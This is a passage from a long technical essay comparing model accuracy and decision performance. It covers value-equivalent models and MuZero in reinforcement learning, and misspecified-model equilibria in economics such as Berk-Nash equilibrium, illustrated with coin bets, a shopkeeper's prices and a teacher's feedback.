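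Grimm and colleagues also proved that the candidate with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent to the truth even when another candidate is. They tested whether this matters in practice on three small tasks: crossing a grid of four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data by acting at random, learned a model from it, planned with the model and ran the resulting policy in the real task. They also limited the models' capacity. On the first two tasks, this roughly meant that a model had to sort all the states into a few groups and predict what comes next from the group alone. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than those trained for likelihood, especially under tight limits. This is the pattern we would expect if the argument from limited models is right, although these tasks were much simpler than most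 that agents face.

### Getting only the values right

Choosing the functions is hard because an agent rarely knows in advance which ones its planning will produce. It is also easy to include functions that make the model predict more than it needs to. For example, a valid function could give 1 to every state with blue walls and 0 to the rest, and including it would force the model to predict the colour of the walls.

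Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value in every state:

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

Here ṽ is the value under the model and v is the true value. The condition applies only to the values that repeated updates converge to, not to each update of an arbitrary guess. The colour of the walls doesn't affect any policy's reward, so a model in which the walls change colour at random can still meet the condition.

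The set of acceptable models no longer has to shrink to one, even when Π contains every possible policy. Any model in the set still leads to an optimal policy, because it values every policy correctly and so ranks them correctly. In a grid of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a properly value equivalent model in which the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. The false moves balanced out, so every policy kept its true value. The model would fail a test of its predicted paths, but planning with it still produces an optimal policy.

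The guarantee needs correct values only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because at least one of these is always optimal. But it needs correct values for all of them, because a single policy that the model undervalues could be the only optimal one. A world with 100 states and four actions has 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60, so an agent can try only a tiny share of them. For the rest, it has to rely on the model to generalize.

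### MuZero

Several AI systems had used models of this kind before the theory existed. The best known is MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, described in *Nature* in 2020. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead using the actual rules of the game, while MuZero used a model it had learned. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and outscored earlier systems on Atari video games.

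He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain the training. One neural network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the internal state. A second takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third takes an internal state and predicts its value and the best policy there. To train all three, MuZero starts from a recorded position, runs the model through the next K actions from the record and adds up the errors:

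Loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over the K steps

MuZero trains its reward prediction to match the reward the agent actually received. It trains its value prediction to match the actual reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after, and its policy to match the share of the search that went to each move. No part of the loss compares a predicted board or screen with the real one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of model as a misspecification suited to the task, since it can be right about values while wrong about most of what the agent will observe.

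Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the error that must be zero for proper value equivalence. But the bound covers only the agent's current policy, while their guarantee of optimal planning requires the error to be zero for every deterministic policy. When they added a loss term for the agent's earlier policies, the agent's median score over 57 Atari games improved slightly.

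He and colleagues tested how reliable the learned model was when actions departed from the current policy. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Even for the policy that had produced the training data, the model predicted rewards well only a few steps ahead. For other sequences of actions, its errors were larger when the agent was less likely to choose the sequence. This is a serious fault in a model used for planning, because planning is meant to find better actions than those the agent already takes.

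They then had the agents search for good moves using the model, without the learned policy's guidance about which moves to try first. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance, search improved on the learned policy in the two control tasks, though much less than search with the true rules did. In Breakout, it never beat the learned policy. He and colleagues suggest that the guidance helps partly by keeping the search among moves that the model evaluates accurately. Their test was harsher than normal play because they also removed MuZero's learned values from the search. It also didn't include Go or chess. But it shows that training for value equivalence doesn't guarantee a value equivalent model.

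### Flaws in the training

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that losses like MuZero's can prefer a wrong model to the true one, even with unlimited data. The problem arises when the model makes random predictions. At each training step, the agent draws one next state from the model and one from the world, and the loss is the squared gap between their values. On average, this comes to:

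(gap between the two average values)² + variance of values in the model + variance of values in the world

Only the first term matters for planning, but the second gives an advantage to models that vary too little. Suppose an action leads with equal chances to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, so its true average is 5. One candidate model is the truth, and the other always predicts a state worth 7:

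Loss of the true model = 0 + 25 + 25 = 50

Loss of the "always 7" model = 4 + 0 + 25 = 29

Training picks the second model, and the agent would then turn down a sure 6 to take this action. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the model's own variance from the loss, which the agent can do by drawing several predictions to estimate that variance. The correction lowers the true model's loss to 25 and leaves the second model's at 29.

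A second flaw remains even if the model is perfect. MuZero learns its values partly by comparing an imagined future state with a real one, and chance may make the two differ. If the imagined state is good and the real one is bad, training lowers the estimate for the good state. If this were the only training, both estimates would end up at 5 and would no longer distinguish the two states. Correcting for the variance doesn't solve this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values separately.

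The original MuZero avoids both problems because its model always makes the same prediction from the same state and action. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can give correct one-step values even in a random world. In the example, the model could predict a single state worth 5. In their experiments with random models, the correction reduced value errors on small artificial problems, except where the world was nearly deterministic. It also clearly improved a MuZero-style agent controlling a simulated humanoid but made less difference with a simulated dog.

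### Learning only from payoffs

Rewards can also be too rare to learn from. In a maze whose only reward is at the exit, a model trained on rewards and values alone learns almost nothing until the agent happens to get out, even though every step reveals something about where the walls are. An agent that learns to predict what it will see can use that information from the start.

Many newer agents therefore combine the two approaches. Voelcker and colleagues describe a common addition to MuZero's loss that trains the model to predict its own next internal state, which gives it something to learn before the value estimates are any good. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a study of a robot-control system, gives evidence that predicting more than value can improve the value predictions. A version of its world model that predicted only value was the fastest, at 0.11 seconds, but its value predictions were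 less accurate. The paper suggests that this version did not exploit the model's ability to predict the future.

A model trained to match bad value estimates will learn their mistakes. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) discusses a loss meant to prevent this. It trains the model to predict the next state, but penalizes errors most in the features that affect value. With a large neural network, it reached much the same solution as training for likelihood. It did better when the network had fewer layers or the state included irrelevant features. So training for use helped mainly when the model couldn't represent everything.

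### Models that are useful because they are wrong

In the examples so far, a false model at best matches the true one, but *Should Models Be Accurate?* (Saleh, Martin and colleagues, 2022) argues that a false model can be better when learning speed matters. Suppose ten states have the same value and lead to the same places. An agent that practises with the true model has to learn each state's value separately. If a false model merges the ten states into one, the agent can update all ten values at once and needs a tenth as many practice steps.

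One test of the idea used a small grid in which the rewards changed every 300 episodes. A model learned to generate artificial experiences and was adjusted according to how much training on them improved an agent's value estimates. These estimates were more accurate than those of an agent that replayed real experiences, even when the replay included only experiences that stayed valid after the rewards changed. The result is narrow because the agent made no choices, so the test measured how well it predicted its rewards, and because the methods used for comparison replayed stored experiences instead of learning a model.

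Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, deliberately make the model optimistic. They train the model and the policy to maximize the same quantity, which is a guaranteed lower limit on the logarithm of the agent's true expected reward. The model that does this best multiplies the true probability of each course of events by its reward, then rescales:

Model's probability of a course of events ∝ true probability × total reward

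Suppose an action has a 10% chance of paying 10 and a 90% chance of paying 1. The products are 1 and 0.9, so the model gives the large prize a probability of about 53%. An agent that took this at face value would expect about 5.7, when the true average is 1.9. To prevent this, the method changes the reward as well. It takes the logarithm of each reward and subtracts a penalty for how far the model exaggerated that outcome:

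Large prize: ln 10 − ln(0.526/0.1) ≈ 0.64

Small prize: ln 1 − ln(0.474/0.9) ≈ 0.64

Both results equal ln 1.9, the logarithm of the true expected reward, so in this simple case the exaggeration does no harm. Eysenbach and colleagues proposed that an optimistic model could draw the agent towards rewards it might otherwise be slow to find, and their simulations supported this. But the model is safe only when used with the altered rewards. If it were used on its own to forecast, it would badly overstate the chances of success.

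### Forecasts for a single decision

Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, have a simpler version of the same idea. A firm forecasts quantities such as travel times or demand, then uses a program to find the best plan for those forecasts. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed training the forecasting model on the regret of the resulting plan. Wei and colleagues include this work in a broader field called decision-focused learning.

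Suppose a van can go by motorway, which takes 30 minutes, or by a back road, which takes 34. One model forecasts 33 minutes for the motorway and 32 for the back road. Its forecasts are off by at most three minutes, but they lead the van to take the back road, for a regret of four minutes. Another model forecasts 50 minutes for the motorway and 60 for the back road. Its forecasts are off by 20 and 26 minutes, but the van takes the motorway, so the regret is zero.

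Regret is hard to train on directly because neural networks learn by making small adjustments that reduce the loss, but regret stays the same until the chosen route changes, and then it jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead trained on a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the regret. Using regret alone also has a drawback. With the second forecast, a customer who asks when the van will arrive would get an answer that is 20 minutes off.

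### Updating on what each model would have earned

Massari and Newton apply the same principle to Alice's coin, where Bayesian updating led her to trust the 0.45 model and guess tails. Their alternative learning rule keeps the form of Bayesian updating but changes the probabilities that go into it. First, it finds the best action x according to each model. Then it replaces the model's own probabilities with new ones based on what that action would earn under each outcome y:

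New probability of y = exp(payoff of x if y happens) / Σ exp(payoff of x under each possible outcome)

Finally, the agent updates in the usual way, as if these were the models' forecasts.

Under the 0.45 model, the better bet is tails, which pays 1 if the coin lands tails and 0 otherwise. The model's new probabilities are therefore e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, for tails and 0.27 for heads. Under the 0.9 model, the better bet is heads, so its new probabilities are 0.73 for heads and 0.27 for tails. Each head now multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 model by e, about 2.72, and each tail divides them by e. Ten typical tosses, with seven heads and three tails, multiply the odds by e⁴, or about 55. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the same ten tosses multiplied the odds by about 1.3 in favour of the 0.45 model, which leads to the worse bet.

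Under the new rule, Alice in effect adds up what she would have earned by following each model and trusts the one with the higher total. She would also choose 0.95 over 0.49, the pair for which switching to the Brier score didn't help. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, so the two rules agree for the investor who values her payout by its logarithm.

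Massari and Newton also define the state that such learners reach when several of them interact. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In a misspecified Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another model that they consider possible. In symbols, with θ for a model and x for an action that is best according to it:

(θ*, x*) has the highest true payoff of all the pairs (θ, x) open to the player, given what the others do

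For Alice alone, the equilibrium is to hold the 0.9 model and guess heads. Massari and Newton prove that every finite game they study has an equilibrium if members of the same population can hold different models.

The rule can only choose among the models that an agent already considers. In a simplified version of one of Massari and Newton's games, Alice and Bob each decide whether to play safe or join a project. They earn 5 each if both join and 2 each if both play safe. If only Alice joins, she earns nothing and Bob earns 1. If only Bob joins, he earns 1 and she earns 4. Joining is worthwhile for Alice only if the chance that Bob joins is above two-thirds. If all her models put it at one-half or less, she will play safe whatever she learns. Bob's best reply is to play safe too, so both earn 2 instead of 5. Learning from payoffs therefore can't make up for a poor set of models. A Bayesian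 with the same models would also play safe, so the example doesn't favour either way of learning.

The rule also doesn't determine which model to believe. Suppose Alice adds the true value, 0.7, to her candidates and starts with equal weights on all three. A Bayesian would settle on 0.7. Under the new rule, 0.7 and 0.9 always get the same weight, however many tosses she sees, because both lead her to guess heads. Alice ends up with equal weights on the two, which average 0.8. That does no harm while she is guessing tosses. But if someone offers her a ticket that pays a dollar on heads for 75 cents, she will buy it and lose 5 cents on average, whereas the Bayesian would refuse. She could avoid the mistake by scoring the models again for the new bet, but only if she had kept a record of the tosses.

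The same difficulty arises when inferring what an agent believes from how it values its options. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies how to recover an agent's world model from its policy, its rewards and the values it gives to actions. In the earlier example with three possible next states, a range of models would fit an agent that gives the next state an average value of 5.

Massari and Newton recommend their rule over Bayes' rule only when something outside the agent sets the standard, such as investment returns for a fund manager or survival for an organism. Otherwise, they accept the usual argument for Bayes' rule, which derives it from axioms about consistent preferences and beliefs.

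Unlike many agents, Alice also always knows what the other guess would have earned, because the coin lands the same way whatever she guesses. A shopkeeper who charges $10 doesn't find out how many people would have bought at $2, and has to try both prices to compare them.

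## When the agent's own actions produce the data that test its model

The shopkeeper's sales records test her model of demand only at the price she charges. If she changed her price, she would get different data, and a different model might fit them best.

Many economists who study agents like her ask only for consistency, rather than accuracy or performance, when none of an agent's candidate models is true. Her beliefs must fit the data her own actions produce as well as any of her candidate models can, and her actions must be the best ones according to those beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo trace the idea to Frank Hahn, who held in 1973 that equilibrium requires that new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory.

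### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) gives one version of this standard for games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about situations that never arise can be wrong, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they would have to be right as well.

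The same thing can happen to someone acting alone. Suppose the shopkeeper would sell 34 items a day on average at $2 but only 2 at $10, and the items cost her nothing. She charges $10, correctly expects to sell 2, and wrongly believes that she would sell only 9 at $2. She therefore thinks that $10 brings in $20 a day and that $2 would bring in $18. Her forecasts are correct for the price she charges, but her regret is $48 a day, because $2 would actually bring in $68.

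This shopkeeper may well have the true model among her candidates. She stays wrong because she lacks data, and a few days at $2 would correct her mistake. She might still have good reason not to try it, if she is confident that she would lose more money during the trial than she could gain from what she learned.

In other cases the agent's model is misspecified but still fits her data perfectly. Esponda and Pouzo discuss an example from Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack about an overconfident worker. Her average output is the sum of her ability and effort, multiplied by a rate of return. Suppose her true ability and the true return are both 1, but she is certain that her ability is 2 and tries to learn only the return. If effort a reduces her payoff by a²/2, her best effort equals the return.

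Suppose she starts with the right effort, 1. She produces 2 on average, but someone with an ability of 2 would produce 3, so she concludes that the return is only 2/3 and cuts her effort to 2/3. Her output falls to 1.67, which she can explain only by a return of 0.625, so she cuts her effort again. Her effort eventually settles at 0.618, where her model predicts her average output exactly. Each revision fits her latest output perfectly but lowers her true payoff, which falls from 1.5 to 1.43.

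### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Usually no candidate fits the data exactly. For this case, Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combined Nash's idea with Berk's result that a Bayesian ends up with the candidates that have the lowest KL divergence from the truth. Let σ(x) be the share of the time that an agent takes action x. For a single agent, her behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if she can hold a belief that meets two conditions:

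1. Every action she uses has the highest expected payoff according to the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to the models θ with the lowest weighted divergence:

Σ σ(x) × KL(true outcomes of x, outcomes of x under θ), summed over all actions x

This measure gives zero weight to actions she never takes, so a model can be completely wrong about them without scoring any lower.

The weighted divergence is zero in a self-confirming equilibrium, but in a Berk-Nash equilibrium it only has to be as low as the candidate models allow. If the truth is among the candidates, the lowest value is zero, so every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also single out one prediction for every action, including unused ones, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

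In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a teacher praises or criticises each of a student's performances and then sees the next one. The performances are independent of each other and of the feedback, but the teacher assumes that each one will equal the last plus some effect of what she said. She mostly criticises bad performances, and the next one is usually better by chance, so criticism seems to work. Praise seems to do harm because it mostly follows good performances, and the next one is usually worse.

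The teacher dislikes giving undeserved feedback, which keeps her from criticising everything. Suppose that criticising a good performance lowers her payoff by twice the amount by which the performance beats the average. Under Esponda and Pouzo's equilibrium condition, she then criticises about 81% of performances, although she would do best to criticise only the worse half. She believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43. These figures depend partly on her own policy, because the more selective she is with praise, the more performance tends to drop after it.

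Some misspecified models do no harm in equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker whose tax rate rises with her income. If she assumes that tax takes the same share of any income, she confuses her average rate with the rate on her next dollar and works too much. If she instead assumes a fixed charge plus a constant rate, her model is still wrong, but when random changes in her income follow a normal distribution, the constant rate that fits best equals the expected rate on her next dollar, so she works the right amount.

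### The seller who keeps changing her price

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a seller with a misspecified model may never settle on a price. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, she can charge $2 or $10, and true average sales are again 34 and 2 a day. She believes that demand follows a straight line:

Sales = a − b × price + random noise

The line with a = 42 and b = 4 matches average sales at both prices. But she considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5, so her model is misspecified. She assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the line with the lowest average squared error in its predicted average sales also has the lowest KL divergence.

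| Days on which she charges $10 | Best-fitting line | Predicted sales at $2 | Predicted sales at $10 | Price that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 − 3 × price | 34 | 10 | $10 |
| All | Any from 33 − 3.1 × price to 37 − 3.5 × price | 26.8 to 30 | 2 | $2 |
| 1 in 36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 33.3 | 6.7 | Neither |

If she always charges $2, the best line predicts her sales exactly. But it also predicts 10 sales at $10, which would bring in $100 a day instead of $68, so she raises her price. She then sells only 2 items a day. If she stays at $10 for long enough, the best lines again predict her sales exactly, but they also imply that she could make at least $53.60 a day at $2 instead of $20, so she lowers her price.

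Which line is more accurate depends on the price she charges. The line 40 − 3 × price is exactly right at $2 but overestimates sales by eight at $10, while 37 − 3.5 × price is exactly right at $10 but underestimates sales by four at $2. Each line therefore fits perfectly as long as she charges the price that it predicts will earn her less.

The only equilibrium is a mixture of the two prices. The two look equally good when 2(a − 2b) = 10(a − 10b), which simplifies to a = 12b. Suppose she charges $10 on a share s of days. When s is small, the best fit has a at its upper limit of 40 and

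b = (3 + 92s) / (1 + 24s)

If a = 12b, then b = 10/3 and s = 1/36. The line that fits her records makes $10 look better if she has charged it less than 1/36 of the time, and $2 look better if she has charged $10 more often than that.

Esponda and Pouzo's main argument for their equilibrium is that it describes the behavior that learning leads to. They prove that if a Bayesian learner's choices settle on one action, that action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In this example, neither price is an equilibrium by itself, so the seller never settles on one. But if the share of days at each price settles, it must settle at 35/36 for $2 and 1/36 for $10.

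In equilibrium she expects to take $66.67 a day at either price. She actually takes $68 a day at $2 and $20 a day at $10. Her average over all days is still $66.67, so her total takings never surprise her. If she sorted her receipts by price, she would see after a few days at each price that $10 was a mistake. She keeps going back to $10 because she interprets every sale using a set of lines, none of which fits both prices.

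### Better fit, lower earnings

Sellers with better models would presumably earn more and eventually displace her. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) examines when this happens. In its theory, each generation inherits a set of candidate models but not its parents' beliefs. Each generation fits the candidates to the previous generation's data and acts on those that fit best, but the sets that become more common are those whose holders earn more. Fudenberg and Lanzani compare this process to cross-validation, in which a statistician fits models to one part of the data and chooses between them by how well they do on another.

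They then let a few "mutants" consider a slightly larger set of models than everyone else. The effect depends on which part of the data the original set explained badly, as two versions of the seller's problem show.

In one version, sellers consider intercepts (values of a) from 28 to 32 and slopes (values of b) from 1.5 to 2.5. In equilibrium they charge $2 only a quarter of the time, so they earn an average of $32 a day. Mutants who allow slightly steeper slopes fit the data better and always charge $2. Their greater accuracy raises their earnings to $68 a day, so they spread.

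In the other version, the intercept can go up to 40 and the slope up to 10/3. There are many equilibria, and in all of them sellers believe the line 40 − 3.33 × price. In one, they charge $2 on 35 days in 36, as before. Almost all the data come from $2, where sales are higher than the line predicts, so the mutants improve their fit mainly by raising the intercept. That makes $10 look slightly better than $2, so they always charge $10. The mutants die out because they earn $20 a day while the others earn $66.67. If the others had charged $2 on fewer than about 97% of days, the poor sales at $10 would have affected the fit more. The mutants would then have steepened the slope instead, charged $2 and spread.

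Esponda and Pouzo's original seller has the same equilibrium behaviour and belief as the sellers in the 35-in-36 case, but she considers slopes up to 3.5. A mutant who allowed slightly higher intercepts could now also steepen the slope to improve the fit, and would end up charging $2 every day. So whether a better-fitting model raises profit can depend on parameter values that nobody currently believes.

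More drastic changes to a model can also leave agents worse off. In another of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5. The tax rate on extra income jumps from a sixth to eleven-twelfths once income passes 5.33. Workers who assume a flat tax choose 5, though 4 would be best. Mutants who allow the rate to rise smoothly with income fit the data better. But everyone's data come from incomes near the jump, so the mutants conclude that tax rises steeply at every level. They choose 3 and earn less than the workers who assume a flat tax.

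### Which equilibria last

Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that an equilibrium can survive any mutation that doesn't improve the fit, because the mutants have no reason to act differently. A self-confirming equilibrium already fits perfectly, so it can survive any mutation. The overconfident worker would keep her belief about her ability even if some of her colleagues began to consider the truth, because the truth doesn't predict her output any better. But an equilibrium that is neither self-confirming nor optimal can't resist mutants who add the true model to the set of models they consider.

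A slightly larger set of models also makes no difference if one action is strictly best under every best-fitting model, because a small change in beliefs won't change the action. When mutants drop a whole assumption, such as tax being proportional to income, the result depends on whether the action they switch to earns more than the old one.

Fudenberg and Lanzani also show that mutants can overturn an equilibrium while earning less than everyone else, if their actions produce data that other people can use. Their example is thalidomide. Doctors began prescribing it for morning sickness because they noticed a similarity to insomnia, which the drug was known to relieve. It caused terrible harm to unborn children. But the disaster also showed that the drug blocks the growth of blood vessels, and doctors later used it successfully against myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They could use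 that discovery without accepting the original idea about morning sickness.

Comparing models by accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that people will settle on the true one either. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba studies people who compare their model with a rival. A misspecified model can persist even when the rival is correct and data are unlimited, if it predicts outcomes well in an equilibrium and the person's starting beliefs are concentrated near that equilibrium. A simple wrong model combined with firm beliefs can be more persistent than a complicated correct one.

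### Worse on both scores

Massari and Newton (2026), in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, object that consistency isn't a sensible goal. They describe Berk-Nash equilibrium as the outcome of an imaginary game in which one player chooses the actions with the highest payoff given the beliefs, and the other chooses the beliefs with the best fit given the actions. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player can make the best choice given the other's, yet the outcome can be worse for both than another they could have reached.

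The seller is an example. In slides for a talk on the paper, Massari and Newton keep her equilibrium belief, 40 − 3.33 × price, but have her charge $2 every day. This is consistent with her belief, because $2 and $10 look equally good to her. Her average takings rise from $66.67 to $68, and her average KL divergence falls from 0.52 to 0.22 because she no longer sees sales at $10, which her model predicts badly.

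| Belief and price | Takings per day | KL divergence | Is the price best, given the belief? | Does the belief fit best, given the price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 3.33 × price; $10 on 1 day in 36 | $66.67 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 − 3.33 × price; always $2 | $68.00 | 0.22 | Yes | No |
| 40 − 3 × price; always $2 | $68.00 | 0 | No | Yes |

The Berk-Nash equilibrium, in the top row, is the only one that passes both consistency tests, but it has the worst accuracy and performance. The objection applies only partly to Alice's coin, because her guesses don't affect the tosses. Her Berk-Nash equilibrium is to believe 0.45 and guess tails, which maximizes her log score but not her payoff.

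Massari and Newton propose that the agent should instead choose a model and an action together. Only pairs in which the action is best according to the model are allowed. Among these, the agent picks the pair with the highest weighted sum of the two scores:

Goal = α × expected payoff + (1 − α) × expected log-likelihood

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, only payoff counts, as in the misspecified Nash equilibrium that Massari and Newton proposed in 2020. For any weight strictly between 0 and 1, the pair the agent chooses is Pareto efficient, meaning no other allowed pair is better on one score without being worse on the other. If such a pair existed, its weighted sum would be higher and the agent would have chosen it.

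With even a small weight on accuracy, Alice can distinguish the true value, 0.7, from 0.9, which she couldn't do with the payoff-only rule. Both values lead to the same payoff, but 0.7 fits the data better, so she chooses it under the mixed rule.

### What sets the weight

The seller always charges $2, whatever the weight α. If α is below 1, she believes the line 40 − 3.33 × price, because that line and the $2 price are the best allowed pair on both scores. If α = 1, she may believe any line that supports the price.

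For Alice's original coin, the weight decides the answer. The 0.9 model earns 40 cents a toss more, and the 0.45 model has a log score higher by about 0.026. So she should use the 0.9 model if

α × 0.4 > (1 − α) × 0.026

This holds when α is above about 6%. With the other pair of candidates, 0.49 and 0.95, the gap in log score is wider and the threshold is about 37%.

These percentages depend on the unit in which Alice counts her winnings. If she used cents, the first threshold would fall to less than 0.1%, and if she used hundreds of dollars, it would rise to about 87%. The coin doesn't determine how many dollars a unit of log score is worth, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy matters apart from the money it brings in. That decision is close to the original question of which score defines a better model.

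Massari and Newton defend their goal with an evolutionary argument. If models that bring high payoffs and high accuracy spread faster than others, a society will come to maximize that goal, and people who play Berk-Nash equilibria will die out unless they happen to do well by it. For example, suppose that sellers multiply in proportion to their revenue. Those who always charge $2 grow 2% faster in each generation than those in the Berk-Nash equilibrium, so the ratio of equilibrium sellers to $2 sellers halves about every 35 generations.

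But this argument produces a weight between 0 and 1 only if accuracy itself helps a model spread. Massari and Newton themselves find that evolution selects α = 1 if only payoffs matter for reproduction and each person's luck is independent. They are more guarded in the abstract of the working version (Massari and Newton, 2022), where they claim evolutionary support only when the parameters are "suitably chosen".

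Shared luck changes which measure of payoff evolution favours. Suppose a group triples in good years and shrinks to a fifth of its size in bad ones, and the two are equally common. If each member's luck is independent, the group grows by an average of 60% a year. If all its members have good and bad years together, a good year followed by a bad one leaves the group at 60% of its original size, so it eventually dies out. Evolution then favours the model with the highest average logarithm of payoff, but accuracy still matters only through its effect on payoff.

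Massari and Newton also consider imitation. If people switch only when they meet someone who does better on both scores, any pair that another pair beats on both will disappear. That would remove the seller's Berk-Nash behaviour, but it wouldn't settle the choice between Alice's two models, because each does better on a different score.

### In defence of consistency

Critics quoted in the slides say that Massari and Newton misread the theory. They argue that economists mostly present Berk-Nash equilibrium as a result of learning, which nobody needs to have chosen as a goal. They add that learning is well known to lead to inefficient results in some cases, just as ordinary Nash equilibria can be inefficient. This is a good reply if the question is how people with misspecified models behave, but it doesn't help decide which model the seller should use.

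A better reply is that the seller can't stay at Massari and Newton's solution if she learns from evidence in the usual way. At $2, she sells an average of 34 items a day, but her line predicts 33.3. Another line she considers possible, 40 − 3 × price, predicts 34. After 20 days, a typical sales record would favour that line by about 85 to 1. To stay at the solution, she would have to keep rejecting this line even though it fits her average sales better, because believing it would lead her to charge $10. Massari and Newton acknowledge that a standard Bayesian wouldn't reach their solution.

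Another argument for Bayes' rule is that an agent who departs from it can be exploited. A Dutch book is a series of bets that someone accepts one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) prove that an agent who is offered a bet after each discovery is safe from Dutch books only if she updates by Bayes' rule, and that this holds even if her models are misspecified. They also show that to avoid a series of bets that loses money on average, she needs the correct account of how the data arise as well as Bayes' rule. So a misspecified agent has a reason to be consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee her good results.

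Consistency also requires less information. The seller needs only her own records to find the line that fits them best. An agent using Massari and Newton's learning rule must know what every allowed pair of model and action would have earned. They assume a population in which some people follow each pair and everyone can learn from the results. A seller who tries both prices could use the rule without such a population. But the shopkeeper has only ever charged $10, and a rule that rewards high payoffs gives her no way to discover the $68.

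Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) offers a way to keep Bayesian updating and still limit the damage. Lanzani shows that an agent who fully trusts misspecified models can earn less in the long run than a safe option would guarantee. For example, the sellers who charged $2 only a quarter of the time expected to take $50 a day at either price, so they would have refused an offer of $40 a day to rent their shops, even though they averaged only $32.

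Lanzani's agent updates her beliefs in the usual way, but she becomes more cautious in her choices when even her best models explain the past badly. For each model q, she values an action as follows, then averages over the models:

Value = lowest, over all possible distributions p, of [expected payoff under p + KL(p, q)/λ]

The agent imagines that the true distribution is worse than her model's, but gives less weight to distributions further from the model's. The parameter λ measures her distrust: as it approaches zero she trusts the model completely, and as it grows she plans for the worst case.

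For the seller who expects $50 either way, the formula gives 50 − 2λ for charging $2 and 50 − 50λ for charging $10, because random changes in sales matter more at the higher price. Even slight distrust makes her prefer $2, which happens to be the better price. If λ is above 5, she prefers the $40 rent, which is better than the $32 she was averaging but worse than the $68 she could have had at $2, so too much distrust also costs her money.

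The important choice is therefore how quickly distrust should grow. Lanzani looks for a rule that does at least as well as the safest option when the models are all wrong and leaves no regret in the long run when one of them is right. He proves that the only agents who achieve both are those who judge their models by the likelihood ratio, a standard statistical test of fit. Agents who are too forgiving of their models end up in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if their behaviour settles, and those who are too demanding end up planning for the worst.

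Lanzani cites some evidence that people hold back from acting on models they believe. In a study of income tax by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, about 40% of people had beliefs that fitted a simple flat-rate rule, but 20% fewer acted on it. Lanzani would expect this of people who suspect their model is too simple, but the finding doesn't show that a poor fit to past data made them suspicious.

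## How far accuracy and performance separate in learned models

Economists gave Alice and the seller each a narrow set of candidate models, chosen to illustrate a conflict between accuracy and performance. Neural networks can fit a much wider range of patterns, so the conflict might be rare in models that learn from data. AI researchers have tested this by measuring accuracy and performance on many trained models, and by changing a model's errors to see how the agent's choices change.

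### Cart-pole and half-cheetah

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to a gap between how the models in planning agents are usually trained and how they are used. Researchers train the model, without using the reward, to maximize the likelihood of the next step in recorded data. A planner then uses the model to find the actions with the highest predicted reward.

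"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the log-likelihood of learned models with the reward that a planner earned by using them, averaged over ten trials. It tested 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run. Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over every situation that the task allows.

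This makes sense if accuracy matters mainly in the situations an agent will meet. A cart-pole model can get a much lower accuracy score for mispredicting a pole that has almost hit the floor, but a good controller never lets the pole fall that far.

Even on relevant data, a high likelihood doesn't guarantee good control. Lambert and colleagues started with a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only its final layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood on data from the planner's own runs. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same, except at a single moment about 25 steps in. So a small error in the wrong place can ruin a plan, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an error, because the researchers deliberately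 searched for this one.

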